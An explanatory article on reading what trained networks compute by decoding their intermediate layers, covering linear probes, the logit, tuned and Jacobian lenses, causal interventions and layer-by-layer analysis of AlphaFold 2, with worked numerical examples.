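# Reading the algorithm a trained network has learned by decoding its intermediate layers

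## What does it mean to read an algorithm from a network's layers?

A deep neural network turns an input into an answer through a series of layers. Each layer takes in an array of numbers, transforms it and passes the new array, called a representation, to the next layer. An image classifier starts from pixels and ends with one score per category. A language model starts from text and ends with one score for every word or word fragment that could come next. A protein structure predictor starts from a sequence of amino acids and ends with the positions of atoms in space. Many of these networks repeat the same group of operations, called a block, dozens of times, with different weights (the numbers that training adjusts) each time. Engineers choose the layout of the blocks, but what the blocks compute results from training, which changes the weights until the network's final answers are right.

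Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover this procedure. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define the field as studying the inner computations of neural networks and "translating them into human-understandable algorithms". They compare this to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program, an analogy they take from Chris Olah. They also divide the methods into observation, which leaves the network unchanged, and intervention, which alters some part and records the effect. Decoding intermediate layers is observation. A researcher takes the array that a trained network holds after each layer and converts it into a form that people can interpret. The order in which information becomes readable across the layers then suggests the order of the steps in the network's computation.

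### The running sum

In older designs each layer replaced the representation it received. Most large networks now use residual connections, in which a layer adds its result to its input. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) defined the building block as y = F(x) + x. Written for a stack of layers, with h_l for the representation after layer l and f_l for the computation inside that layer, this becomes

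h_l = h_(l−1) + f_l(h_(l−1))

and unrolling it from the input to the last layer L gives

h_L = h_0 + f_1(h_0) + f_2(h_1) + … + f_L(h_(L−1)).

The final state is the input plus every layer's contribution. A layer can leave the state almost unchanged by outputting something close to zero, and an early layer's contribution stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. All the states have the same shape within any stretch of the network where the width does not change.

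The last part of the network, the output head, converts h_L into an answer. In a language model the head is little more than one matrix: Bau Lab's notes on transformer models write it as W_U, which projects the final state onto the vocabulary and so yields a score for each entry. In an image classifier the head may average over the positions in the image and apply one further layer. Training fits the head to the final state alone, but because h_20 has the same shape as h_L, nothing prevents a researcher from feeding h_20 to the head instead. The result is the answer that the network would give if it stopped at layer 20. (For language models this procedure is the logit lens.)

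An argument from 2017 gives a reason to expect a sensible result. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, expanded the training loss, the quantity that training reduces, around an intermediate state h_i:

loss(h_L) ≈ loss(h_i) + the sum, over the later blocks j, of f_j(h_j) · ∂loss/∂h_j

Training can lower the loss by making each block add something that moves the state downhill on the loss. On this account, the blocks refine a running answer. The account relies on an approximation that holds only where the blocks make small additions. Experiments on small colour images supported both the account and this limit. The additions pointed downhill at every block, more strongly in the higher ones, and when the researchers applied the classifier after each block of the last stage, accuracy rose gradually from block to block. But in two of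 the four architectures, the first few blocks changed the state by up to twice its own size. Removing them badly damaged the predictions, while removing most later blocks had little effect. Early layers in those networks were building a representation, and there may have been no answer yet to refine.

A head trained on the final layer's state can fail on an earlier one merely because the format differs. The usual remedy is a probe, a small model trained to predict some quantity from a frozen representation. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the linear version and found that the classes became steadily easier to separate with depth. The paper explained this trend as an indirect result of training, which directly constrains only the last layer. Probe accuracy that rises with depth is therefore roughly what one should expect of any trained network.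 Any information about the algorithm has to come from the shape of the accuracy curve and from how the curves for different quantities compare.

### What counts as an algorithm

Here, an "algorithm" is the way a network breaks a task into intermediate results, including the order in which they arise and how they depend on each other. Each part of the task with its own intermediate result is a subproblem. This is a fairly weak sense of the word, since the network need not run a loop or follow a rule that a programmer would recognise.

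The standard toy case is adding three numbers. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) consider a network that outputs x + y + z and the hypothesis that it first solves the subproblem S = x + y and then adds z. A rival algorithm computes y + z first. Both algorithms give the right total for every input and differ only in their intermediate results, so comparing inputs and outputs cannot tell them apart.

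Geiger and colleagues distinguish between such hypotheses with an interchange intervention. For example, we can run the network on (4, 5, 6), record the activations where S = x + y supposedly sits, and substitute them at the same place while running the network on (1, 2, 3). If the hypothesis is right, the network now adds 4 + 5 to 3 and outputs 12. The rival hypothesis, that y + z is stored there, predicts 1 + 5 + 6, which is also 12, so this pair of inputs can't distinguish the two. If the first input is (4, 5, 7) instead, the hypotheses predict 12 and 13 respectively. The method therefore requires the network's output to match the hypothesis's prediction for all pairs of inputs.

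They then applied the method to real networks trained on a hard test of logical inference between sentences, for which a tree-shaped procedure is known to give the right labels. A model based on BERT, a pretrained language network, scored 88% and partly implemented this procedure. An older recurrent design scored 46% and showed no such structure. The search required 154 sets of experiments, covering 14 candidate intermediate results at 11 layers, and each set took a little over an hour. Every set also needed a written-out algorithm to test against, which nobody has for most tasks. Decoding is attractive partly because it can run without a complete hypothesis, and it often provides a first draft of one.

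### Decodable, computed, used

Suppose a decoder recovers x + y from the representation after layer 10. This finding invites three claims of very different strength:

- The sum is decodable at layer 10. A stated kind of decoder can predict it from the numbers there.
- Layer 10 computed the sum. It combined x and y, which had been separate until then.
- Later layers use the sum. If the sum at layer 10 were different, the final answer would change accordingly.

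The finding itself supports only the claim that the information is decodable, and that claim is relative to the decoder. The input to a network fixes its output, so a decoder as powerful as the rest of the network could extract the final answer from layer 0 by doing the remaining computation itself. Similarly, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that an arbitrarily powerful probe measures the mutual information between a representation and a concept, regardless of what the network does with either. Researchers therefore prefer weak decoders, often linear ones, which can do little of the computation themselves. But with a weak decoder, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, a low score may mean that the information is absent or only that the probe is not expressive enough to extract it.

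Claims about the order in which a network works assume that a result is computed at the layer where it becomes decodable. Residual connections make this inference unreliable, because a result that layer 3 wrote into the sum is normally still there at layer 10. Layer 10 should be credited with a result only if the decoder succeeds there and fails at layer 9, and even then layer 10 may only have rearranged something that was already present in a form the decoder could not pick up. A probe may also succeed by detecting a related property instead. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe trained to tell nouns from verbs, which can score well because the representation identifies the word and most words belong to one category, even though the network may never have worked out the category. For this or other reasons, some properties are decodable from the start. *One Mistake, Three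 Layers* (2026) found that membership of a binding pocket, a cavity where other molecules attach to a protein, was decodable after every one of a trunk's 48 blocks, so the first block where it was decodable gave no information about when anything happened.

Being able to decode a value also doesn't show that the network uses it, and Geiger and colleagues construct a network to demonstrate this. For inputs i, j and k, its three internal values are i + j, i + j + k and k, with output weights 0, 1 and 0. A probe reads i + j perfectly from the first value, and the network outputs the correct total, so the case looks just like the addition algorithm above. But the output depends only on the middle value, so overwriting the first value doesn't change the answer.

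Trained networks offer less tidy examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* mentions "leftover" information from earlier processing that later computation never accesses. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) studied language models that miscount repeated items. In one of them, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, a linear probe recovered the correct count with an R² between 0.964 and 0.990 in layers 22 to 26, where the wrong answer took hold. (R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.) The probe found nothing at the embedding layer, before any computation, so the model's layers did produce the count, even though the output did not reflect it.

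Testing whether a model uses a property takes an intervention. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews work that removed properties such as part of speech from a representation by repeatedly training linear probes and projecting out whatever each one used. Properties that a probe could predict very well did not always matter much for the model's task. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke activations into many separate features and deleted them in groups. Deleting features that both the probe and the model relied on flipped the model's output much more often than deleting the same number of features that only the probe relied on, or the same number chosen at random. A good probe can therefore rely on both features that affect the model's behaviour and features that only correlate with it, and inspecting the probe's weights is not enough to tell them apart.

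Interventions also have limits. Removing a set of directions tests whether the model can do without them, but does not locate the computation that produced them. *Refit the Probe* (2026), a study of small networks on simple formal tasks, reports that on a bracket-matching task, ablation did the most damage at an earlier layer than the one where a probe read the relevant variable best. On another task, parity, the damage was too noisy to place at any layer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses and confirming these by other means, which is sound advice if the confirming experiment tests the same claim. For example, an experiment showing that the model uses a variable at layer 30 does not show which layer computed it.

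### Proteins, contacts and related sequences

The most detailed attempts to decode a network block by block concern protein structure prediction. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are twenty common kinds. An amino acid in the chain is called a residue. All residues have the same backbone atoms, including a central carbon called the C-alpha, but they differ in the side chain attached to that carbon. The chain folds into a compact shape, and residues far apart along the chain often end up close together.

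Two local patterns recur in almost all proteins. In an alpha helix, the backbone coils so that each residue lies close to those three or four places further along. In a beta strand, the backbone is stretched out, and hydrogen bonds between backbones hold neighboring strands together in sheets. *Two Stages of Folding* (Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the beta hairpin, two strands running in opposite directions and joined by a short loop. A hairpin is about the smallest motif that requires coordination between residues distant in the sequence. In a fourteen-residue hairpin, residue 1 faces residue 14, residue 2 faces residue 13, and so on up to the loop.

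The separation between two residues is usually measured by the C-alpha distance, which is the distance between their central carbons in ångströms (one Å is a ten-billionth of a metre). Lu and colleagues count two residues as in contact when this distance is under 8 Å; facing residues in a hairpin are typically about 5.5 Å apart. The full table of C-alpha distances determines the shape of the backbone trace, except that a structure and its mirror image have the same table. In the table, a helix appears as a band of short distances along the diagonal and a hairpin as a stripe running across it, so an expert can recognise both before there is a three-dimensional model.

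Evidence about contacts comes from evolution. The same protein exists in many species in slightly different versions, which usually fold alike. Lining these up by position gives a multiple sequence alignment, or MSA. Suppose a positively charged residue touches a negatively charged one. A mutation that reverses one charge weakens the protein, and a second mutation that reverses the other repairs it, so across many species the two positions tend to change together. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021) describes how earlier methods fitted a statistical model to the pairwise correlations in the alignment, then used a neural network to convert the result into a distogram, a table that gives, for every pair of residues, a probability for each range of distances. The predicted distances were often inconsistent with one another, and a separate physics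 program had to find a structure that fit them as closely as possible.

### The parts of AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind entered in a blind prediction contest in 2020, eliminated the separate program. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) trained a single network to go from alignment to atomic coordinates. It takes in the protein's sequence, the MSA and, where available, known structures of related proteins. It has two main stages, a trunk and a structure module.

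The trunk maintains two arrays. The MSA representation has a row for each sequence and a column for each residue. The pair representation has a vector for every pair of residues, so a protein of 200 residues has 40,000 vectors. In OpenFold, an open-source reimplementation, each vector has 128 numbers. A stack of 48 Evoformer blocks updates both arrays through residual connections, so each array is a running sum.

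Within each block, the MSA and pair representations exchange information. An outer product, summed over the sequences, writes from the MSA representation into the pair representation, so correlated changes between two columns can become evidence about the corresponding pair. The pair representation in turn biases the attention that controls how much each residue's entry in the MSA representation draws on the others. A decoder applied only to the pair representation therefore misses any information that is still only in the MSA representation at that block.

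The network also updates the pair representation from its own entries, using triangles of residues. To revise the entry for residues i and j, it combines the entries for i and k and for j and k, for every third residue k, through triangle attention and the triangle multiplicative update. Jumper and colleagues found that either mechanism alone gave high accuracy and that both together did better. The motive was geometric, since distances in real space obey the triangle inequality, which says that the distance from i to j can never exceed the sum of the distances from i to k and from k to j. A table of pairwise distances that breaks this rule describes no possible object. The updates make it easier for the network to keep the pair representation consistent with the rule but do not guarantee it. Khire, Manikandan and colleagues (2026) note in *Match and Correct* that, to their knowledge, nobody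 had tested whether the pair representation satisfies such constraints before they measured it.

The trunk feeds two output heads. The distogram head is a single linear projection of the final pair representation onto distance ranges, used as an auxiliary target during training. The structure module is a small network that receives the pair representation and the MSA row for the input sequence. It places every residue at the origin with the same orientation, then repeatedly moves and rotates them until they form a backbone with side chains attached. The module does not enforce the bonds between neighbouring residues while it works, so at first they can drift apart.

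The whole network then runs again with its own output as an additional input, which Jumper and colleagues call recycling. Their block-by-block analysis covered four passes through 48 blocks, or 192 successive states. Many later studies switch recycling off so that each depth has one state instead of four.

Jumper and colleagues also compared accuracy across proteins with deep and shallow alignments. Accuracy dropped substantially below a median of about 30 sequences per position, and gains beyond 100 were small. They conjectured that the network needs the alignment to find the rough shape early on but not to refine it. They based this conjecture on final accuracies for different proteins, and decoding the intermediate layers is a way to examine it inside the network.

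### Scoring an unfinished answer

Papers in this area repeatedly use two scores to compare a predicted structure with a reference. Both are based on the distance between each C-alpha and its counterpart after the two structures are superimposed as closely as possible.

The TM-score of a protein with L residues is the largest value, over all ways of superposing the structures, of

(1/L) × the sum over residues of 1 / (1 + (d_i / d_0)²)

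where d_i is the error at residue i and d_0 = 1.24 × (L − 15)^(1/3) − 1.8, in ångströms. A perfectly placed residue counts 1, a residue that is off by d_0 counts one half, and a residue far away counts almost nothing. For a protein of 100 residues d_0 is about 3.65 Å, so an error of 10 Å earns 0.12. Because d_0 grows with length, scores for short and long proteins are comparable. The score runs from 0 to 1, and a value above 0.5 generally means that two structures have the same overall fold.

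GDT, the global distance test, runs from 0 to 100 and averages the percentages of residues that a superposition can bring within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å of their true positions. As a rule of thumb, Bouatta and colleagues equate 70 with a correct overall topology, 90 with correct atomic detail including side chains, and anything above 95 with experimental accuracy. AlphaFold 2's median in the 2020 contest was 92.4. Its predecessor had reached 68.5 two years earlier.

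These scores are the main reason structure prediction suits layer-by-layer decoding. A protein model's intermediate answer can be decoded into a three-dimensional shape, and the scores measure how close that shape is to the known structure. A language model's intermediate answer is a list of probabilities for the next word, and a wrong word is seldom partly right. A researcher can also look at the decoded shape and notice problems that are not clear from the score alone, for instance that both halves of a protein have the right shape but sit at the wrong angle to each other, which lowers any score that superposes the whole chain. Jumper and colleagues used this approach in the original AlphaFold 2 paper, training a separate structure module for each of the 48 blocks to get a structure at every depth.

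Decoding an intermediate layer can mislead in ways that depend on the decoder. AlphaFold 2's training losses apply to the trunk's final state, so block 20 need not hold a finished shape. A structure module trained on block 20 has learned from many proteins, and may turn a vague state into a plausible helix that reflects the decoder as much as the trunk. A linear probe that predicts one distance at a time lacks that knowledge of proteins, but it can produce tables of distances that no object in space could have. Khire and colleagues, who used probes for single distances, state that their procedure does not assume that an intermediate pair representation is a complete structural prediction. It measures how much of the final structure a given decoder can recover at that depth.

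## What does a network's own output layer show when it is applied early?

The simplest decoder for an intermediate layer is the network's own output head, because it is already trained. In language models, this method is called the logit lens. Logits are the raw scores that the model computes for every token (a word or fragment of a word) in its vocabulary before converting them into probabilities.

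### From a state to a word

A language model keeps a separate state for each position in the text, and training pushes the final state at each position to predict the next token. For one position and one layer l, the lens takes four steps:

1. Take the state h_l.
2. Apply the model's final normalisation. The usual kind, layer normalisation, subtracts the mean of the components and divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned gain and offset to each component.
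3. Multiply by the output matrix W_U, which has one row per token. A token's logit z is the dot product of its row with the normalised state.
4. Apply the softmax, which gives token v the probability exp(z_v) divided by the sum of exp(z_u) over all tokens u.

The calculation is p_l = softmax(W_U · norm(h_l)). The researcher repeats it for every layer and position and records the top token from each in a grid. The readings for one position, from the first layer to the last, are called a trajectory.

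Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, spell out what the lens omits. The network's real logits are

W_U · norm(h_l + f_(l+1)(h_l) + … + f_L(h_(L−1)))

and the lens sets every term after h_l to zero. "The answer if the network stopped at layer l" therefore means the answer if all later layers added nothing.

### GPT-2 in 2020

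The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method under the name "logit lens" in *interpreting GPT* (2020), although according to a comment below the post, a slightly earlier paper on BERT used essentially the same technique. The post examined the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, which has 48 layers, states of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The main test text was part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper.

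In very early layers the top tokens were sometimes nonsense and sometimes shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech. Deeper layers gave better guesses and converged on the model's final output, even when that output was wrong. After "model with 175", for example, the top token was "million" for some layers and then settled on a comma, but the text continued with "billion". In most cases the final top token already ranked near the top in the middle layers.

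Some answers appeared much later in the network. In one test, the text contained the phrase "when people say plasma" and later repeated it, stopping just before the second "plasma". GPT-2 correctly predicted the word, but the lens ranked it low until the last few layers. In a text that repeated itself exactly, the repetition showed up only in the upper half of the network.

The early layers also differed sharply from the input. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into states and final states into scores, so before the first layer the lens roughly returns the input token. After one layer, it no longer did. nostalgebraist measured the change with the KL divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they differ more. By this measure, the reading after the first layer was already closer to the final output, 47 layers later, than to the input. nostalgebraist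 concluded that GPT-2 discards its input almost immediately.

Commenters pointed out that the KL divergence is not a distance and suggested comparing every layer with the input instead. The jump remained but was much smaller. The input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands, which is high in a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and the first "plasma" was preserved especially well. This weakens the original conclusion considerably. The model had to keep some record of the word to copy it, and a lens that displays only the top token would not show that record.

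### A small example

In a small example with no normalisation, the vocabulary has three tokens and each state has two numbers. The output rows are (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (−1, −1) for C. The states after layers 1, 2 and 3 are (0.2, 0.1), (0.5, 1.5) and (3, 1). For example, the logit of C at layer 2 is −0.5 − 1.5 = −2.

| Layer | State | Logits of A, B, C | Probabilities of A, B, C | Top token |
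|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.2, 0.1, −0.3 | 0.40, 0.36, 0.24 | A |
| 2 | (0.5, 1.5) | 0.5, 1.5, −2 | 0.26, 0.72, 0.02 | B |
| 3 | (3, 1) | 3, 1, −4 | 0.88, 0.12, 0.001 | A |

The reading goes A, B, A. Taken at face value, the network's provisional answer changed to B, with some confidence, and then changed back.

But layer 2 may store its answer with the two coordinates swapped. Its state would then stand for (1.5, 0.5), which gives A a probability of 0.72, and the answer would have been A throughout. Layer 3's update, (2.5, −0.5), fits both accounts. It may bring new evidence for A that outweighs B, or it may combine (1, −1), which swaps the coordinates back, with (1.5, 0.5), which adds further support for A. The three states alone don't show which account is correct. Neither does the high probability at layer 2, since it is valid only if the output head reads that layer correctly.

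### Why the lens works, and where it fails

As nostalgebraist noted, a network could rotate its state at every layer and still compute the same function as GPT-2, and the lens would then produce gibberish. He gave two reasons why trained networks mostly avoid this. First, a residual layer keeps the old coordinates by default, and changing them requires an update that cancels the old state and rewrites it in the new ones. Second, training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. One step of size 1 adds a penalty of 1, while two steps of size ½ add only ½ in total, so weight decay favours spreading a change over many layers. This explanation is plausible, but he did not test it in the post.

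Belrose and colleagues found some evidence that neighbouring layers hold their states in much the same form. They repeated the test of Jastrzębski and colleagues on Pythia 6.9B, a language model with 32 layers, and found that at every layer the update pointed downhill on the loss at least 95% of the time. The alignment was weak, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.05 in magnitude, but far stronger than chance would produce in so many dimensions. Skipping any single layer except the first barely raised the loss.

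Small differences accumulate over many layers. In the larger Pythia 12B, the same researchers compared how the components of the state vary together at each layer and found that this changed steadily with depth. Two components with very large variance appeared at layer 4 and dominated the comparison until the researchers removed them. A lens that relies on such components will incorrectly decode layers that lack them.

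The lens can also be wrong when the average update from a later layer is far from zero. Suppose that layer 3 in the example adds (2.5, −0.5) whatever the input. The state (0.5, 1.5) is then certain to become (3, 1), which gives A. The lens gives B only because it leaves out this constant update.

The lens fails badly on other models. In 2021 nostalgebraist found that it extracted little from GPT-Neo, a family of open language models, and tried running each intermediate state through the network's last layer before decoding it, which helped only partly. Belrose and colleagues used this version on GPT-Neo-2.7B, with an excerpt from the abstract of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, and got no interpretable predictions before layer 21.

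They also measured the lens's systematic bias by averaging the probability it gives each token over a large amount of text and comparing this with the final layer's average. An unbiased lens would match the final layer's average for every token, even if it were often wrong at particular positions. In GPT-Neo-2.7B the divergence between the two sets of averages was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers, so the lens understates the probability of the tokens the model favours by a factor of roughly 16 to 32, on a geometric average. For comparison, the divergence between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, which differ greatly in size, was 0.0068 bits. The lens's predictions across layers therefore can't be a series of reasonable revisions in the light of new evidence, because anyone who knows the bias can predict the direction of the next revision.

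The lens failed differently in BLOOM, a multilingual model, and in Meta's OPT-125M. In more than half the layers, its top token was often the input token. A grid for GPT-2 mostly shows predictions of the next word, whereas one for BLOOM mixes predictions with copies of the current word, without marking which is which. Nonsense or a copy from the lens at some layer is therefore weak evidence that the network has made no progress on its answer there.

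### Splitting the final logit between layers

The same arithmetic can show how much each layer contributed to the final answer. Multiplication by W_U is linear, so without normalisation a final logit is the sum of the logits that W_U assigns to each update separately. Researchers call this direct logit attribution. In the example, the state after layer 1 is (0.2, 0.1), layer 2 adds (0.3, 1.4) and layer 3 adds (2.5, −0.5). This gives

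- A: 0.2 + 0.3 + 2.5 = 3
- B: 0.1 + 1.4 − 0.5 = 1
- A minus B: 0.1 − 1.1 + 3.0 = 2

The difference between two tokens' logits is usually more informative than either logit alone, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Layer 2 raised the logit of A by 0.3 but lowered its probability from 0.40 to 0.26, because it raised the logit of B by more. Each layer's contribution can also be split in two. The attention part of a transformer layer moves information between positions, the feed-forward part works on each position separately, and each adds its own term to the state. The notebook that nostalgebraist published in 2021 looked at these two terms separately.

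Attribution has the same ambiguity as the lens. On the swapped-coordinates account, 2.0 of the 3.0 that layer 3 adds to the margin only restores what layer 2 had already computed. The corrected shares of the three layers would be 0.1, 0.9 and 1.0. More generally, attribution counts only what a layer writes directly in a token's direction. If layer 3 needed something layer 1 wrote to produce its update, attribution does not count that contribution toward layer 1's share.

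Normalisation adds a further complication, because the factor that divides the final state depends on all the layers together. The usual remedy is to compute the factor once for the given input, hold it fixed and divide every contribution by it. The shares then sum exactly. The learned offset adds a constant to each logit, and this constant belongs to no layer. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) extends this idea to a whole network. With the attention weights, gating terms and normalisation factors all fixed at their values for one input, a modern language model is equivalent to a linear system for that input.

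Fixing the factor keeps the sum exact but can give misleading shares. Suppose that normalisation divides a state by its length. The final state (3, 1) has length 3.162, so the logit of A is 0.949, which splits into 0.063, 0.095 and 0.791. Layer 2's share is 0.095, so it seems to help A slightly. But subtracting layer 2's update from the final state leaves (2.7, −0.4), and normalising that raises the logit of A to 0.989. Layer 2 therefore lowered the normalised logit of A, because it lengthened the state mostly in the direction of B.

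The lens normalises each state separately and gives A a different set of values, 0.894, 0.316 and 0.949 across the three layers. Both methods show that layer 2 lowered A relative to B. But in general the sign of a small share can depend on how the researcher treated the normalisation.

### The lens in 2025 and 2026

The main criticisms of the logit lens are now standard. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that the format of intermediate layers doesn't match that of the final layer, and that the method doesn't test whether what it decodes has any causal role. The survey adds that the method is of little use for interventions.

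The lens is still used, partly because it takes very little compute. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, applies it to Google's Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The lower layers give continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". After layer 26, "spider" and "legs" appear among the top tokens, and "eight" follows at layer 29. Here the lens picks up "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer.

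In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic published what they call a "principled refinement of the logit lens". Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, insert one matrix per layer before the normalisation:

lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_l · h_l))

J_l is an averaged Jacobian. A Jacobian is a table of how much a small change in each component of h_l would change each component of the final state. It is computed for the current position and all later ones, then averaged over positions and a thousand prompts. The Jacobian lens is a direct successor to the logit lens. It adds J_l to correct for changes of coordinates between layers, and it reduces to the logit lens when J_l is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged.

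In the A, B, A example, if layer 3 swaps the coordinates and then adds (1.5, 0.5), the Jacobian from layer 2 to layer 3 is the swap. Applying it to (0.5, 1.5) gives (1.5, 0.5), so the reading at layer 2 becomes A. If layer 3 keeps the state and adds evidence from elsewhere in the text, the Jacobian is the identity and the reading stays B. The Jacobian can distinguish the two cases because it uses the computation in layer 3 as well as the state before it. It still misses a constant update, because a constant does not depend on the state. The tuned lens, which trains a matrix and an offset for each layer, can learn that constant.

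The logit lens shows which token would come next if the computation stopped, whereas its successor, the Jacobian lens, shows which words the state makes more likely, on average over many contexts, at this position or any later one. The Jacobian lens therefore predicts the model's next token poorly, and through most of the network it does worse than the plain logit lens. A sequence of its readings lists words that the states make more likely, and it doesn't have to converge steadily on an answer.

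Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts in which the model had to work out a known intermediate word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The Jacobian lens ranked these words higher than the logit lens did on all six sets, modestly on two and substantially on the other four. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, neither lens gave meaningful readings in roughly the first third of the layers. The Jacobian lens began to recover the intermediate words between about 38% and 58% of the depth. From about 62%, the logit lens recovered many of the same words, and in the last few layers the two lenses agreed almost completely. The researchers describe the logit lens as quite useful in practice.

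They also tested causal relevance by removing from the state the direction that each lens associates with the intermediate word. On prompts that require two steps of reasoning, removing the Jacobian direction changed the output about twice as much as removing the logit-lens direction. The survey's criticism is therefore a little too strong, since logit-lens directions also affect the output, though less.

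It is uncertain how widely these results hold. *J-Lens* (2026), an online post, reports a failed replication on GPT-2, the model on which the logit lens first worked. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (2026) calls the method a straightforward upgrade but places it among techniques that identify a network's variables rather than its algorithms. On this view, neither lens explains how a word came to be in the state, except for what one can infer by reading and altering the variables.

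The choice of lens also affects when a variable seems to appear. *J-Space* reports that on the spider prompt, the Jacobian lens shows "spiders" from layer 21 and ranks it first in layers 22 to 24, several layers before "spider" appears in the logit lens. Both lenses were applied to the same model and prompt, so the logit lens alone would have placed this step too late.

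## What changes when a decoder is trained for each layer?

The logit lens may give a poor reading simply because layers differ in format. Researchers can correct for this by training a separate decoder for each layer while keeping the network's weights fixed. Studies differ in how much the decoder can learn and in what they train it to predict, and both choices can change the layer at which an answer seems to appear.

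### From no training to a whole output module

| Decoder | What the researcher trains for each layer | Usual target | Usual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own head (logit lens) | Nothing | None | None |
| Affine map before the head (tuned lens) | A matrix and an offset | The model's final output | KL divergence |
| Linear probe | One weight per component of the state, plus a constant | The true value of a chosen quantity | Squared error or cross-entropy |
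| Nonlinear probe | A small network with hidden layers | The true value of a chosen quantity | Squared error or cross-entropy |
| Retrained output module | A full copy of the output head | The true answer | The network's original training loss |

An affine map multiplies the state by a matrix and adds an offset. Squared error suits numerical targets, such as distances, and cross-entropy suits categories. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the decoder assigns to the correct category. A hidden layer applies a nonlinear function between two linear steps, so a probe with one can combine parts of the state in ways that a weighted sum cannot. Khire and colleagues' distance probes are linear probes, and Jumper and colleagues' structure modules are retrained output modules.

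The rows run roughly from less learning to more, but the number of trained weights does not follow that order. In the largest GPT-2, a linear probe for a single number has 1,601 weights, a tuned-lens map has about 2.6 million, and a new output matrix for one layer would have 80 million. Belrose and colleagues found that such a matrix needed considerably more training than a map placed before the existing matrix and often gave worse predictions.

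### The tuned lens

The tuned lens of 2023 corrects for both constant updates from later layers and changes of coordinates. Belrose and colleagues gave each layer l an offset b_l for the updates and a square matrix A_l for the coordinates, and applied the model's own head to the result:

lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U · norm(A_l · h_l + b_l))

If A_l is the identity matrix and b_l is zero, this is the logit lens. Training adjusts A_l and b_l to reduce the KL divergence between the model's final output p and the lens's output q_l, averaged over many positions in text:

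KL(p ‖ q_l) = the sum, over tokens v, of p(v) · log(p(v) / q_l(v))

This loss does not include the word that actually comes next in the text, so if the model's final output is wrong, training pushes the lens towards the same wrong output.

The researchers started every matrix at the identity and trained for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each. Training a full set of maps took less than an hour on a machine with eight graphics processors. They tested the method on the GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Pythia, OPT and BLOOM families and on GPT-NeoX-20B, using 16.4 million tokens of text. For GPT-Neo they kept the network's last layer in the decoder.

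The tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the logit lens in every model family tested. Perplexity measures how uncertain a prediction is about the next token, and a perplexity of 10 corresponds to an even choice among ten tokens. The tuned lens's perplexity also varied less between independently trained models of the same kind. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens.

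A map trained for one layer usually worked on nearby layers with a modest loss of quality. On Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA 13B, maps trained on LLaMA worked about as well as maps trained on Vicuna itself. These results suggest that the maps capture a stable coordinate system and not just quirks of one layer's states.

### The A, B, A example again

In the three-token example, the logit lens decoded the state after layer 2, (0.5, 1.5), as B. Suppose training produces a map for layer 2 that swaps the two coordinates and has no offset. The state becomes (1.5, 0.5), which decodes as A, so the apparent reversal disappears.

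A learned swap is good evidence about what layer 3 usually does, but weaker evidence about any one text, because the tuned lens uses the same map for layer 2 on every text. If layer 3 swaps the coordinates on every text, the learned swap improves the match everywhere. If layer 3 normally leaves the coordinates alone but added strong evidence for A on this text, the best map is close to the identity, and the tuned lens still gives B.

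An intervention can settle the individual case. Add 1 to the second coordinate after layer 2, which gives (0.5, 2.5), and run layer 3 again:

- If layer 3 swaps the coordinates and then adds (1.5, 0.5), the final state moves from (3, 1) to (4, 1). The lead of A over B grows from 2 to 3.
- If layer 3 keeps the coordinates and adds (2.5, −0.5), the final state moves to (3, 2). The lead of A over B shrinks from 2 to 1.

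If the lead grows, the second coordinate counted towards A at layer 2, so the tuned lens was right. This assumes that the nudge does not change what layer 3 adds.

Layer 3 might also swap the coordinates only in texts that contain a negation. The swap would then be a step in the computation, and B may be a fair description of the state before it. A single affine map cannot reproduce a swap that depends on the text, so the tuned lens would learn some average of the two behaviours and decode both kinds of text somewhat inaccurately.

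Belrose and colleagues ran interventions of this kind on real models. They searched for the direction in the state that changed the tuned lens's output most when erased, then for the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. To erase a direction, they replaced the state's component along it with that component's average over a large sample of text. They then erased the same directions in the model, ran the remaining layers and measured the change in the final output. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model.

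They also checked whether the two outputs changed in the same way, for instance whether both gave higher probability to the same words. In Pythia 160M, agreement was somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer. Agreement was better at later layers for both lenses, so readings from early layers are a poorer guide to how the model will use the state.

### Work since 2023

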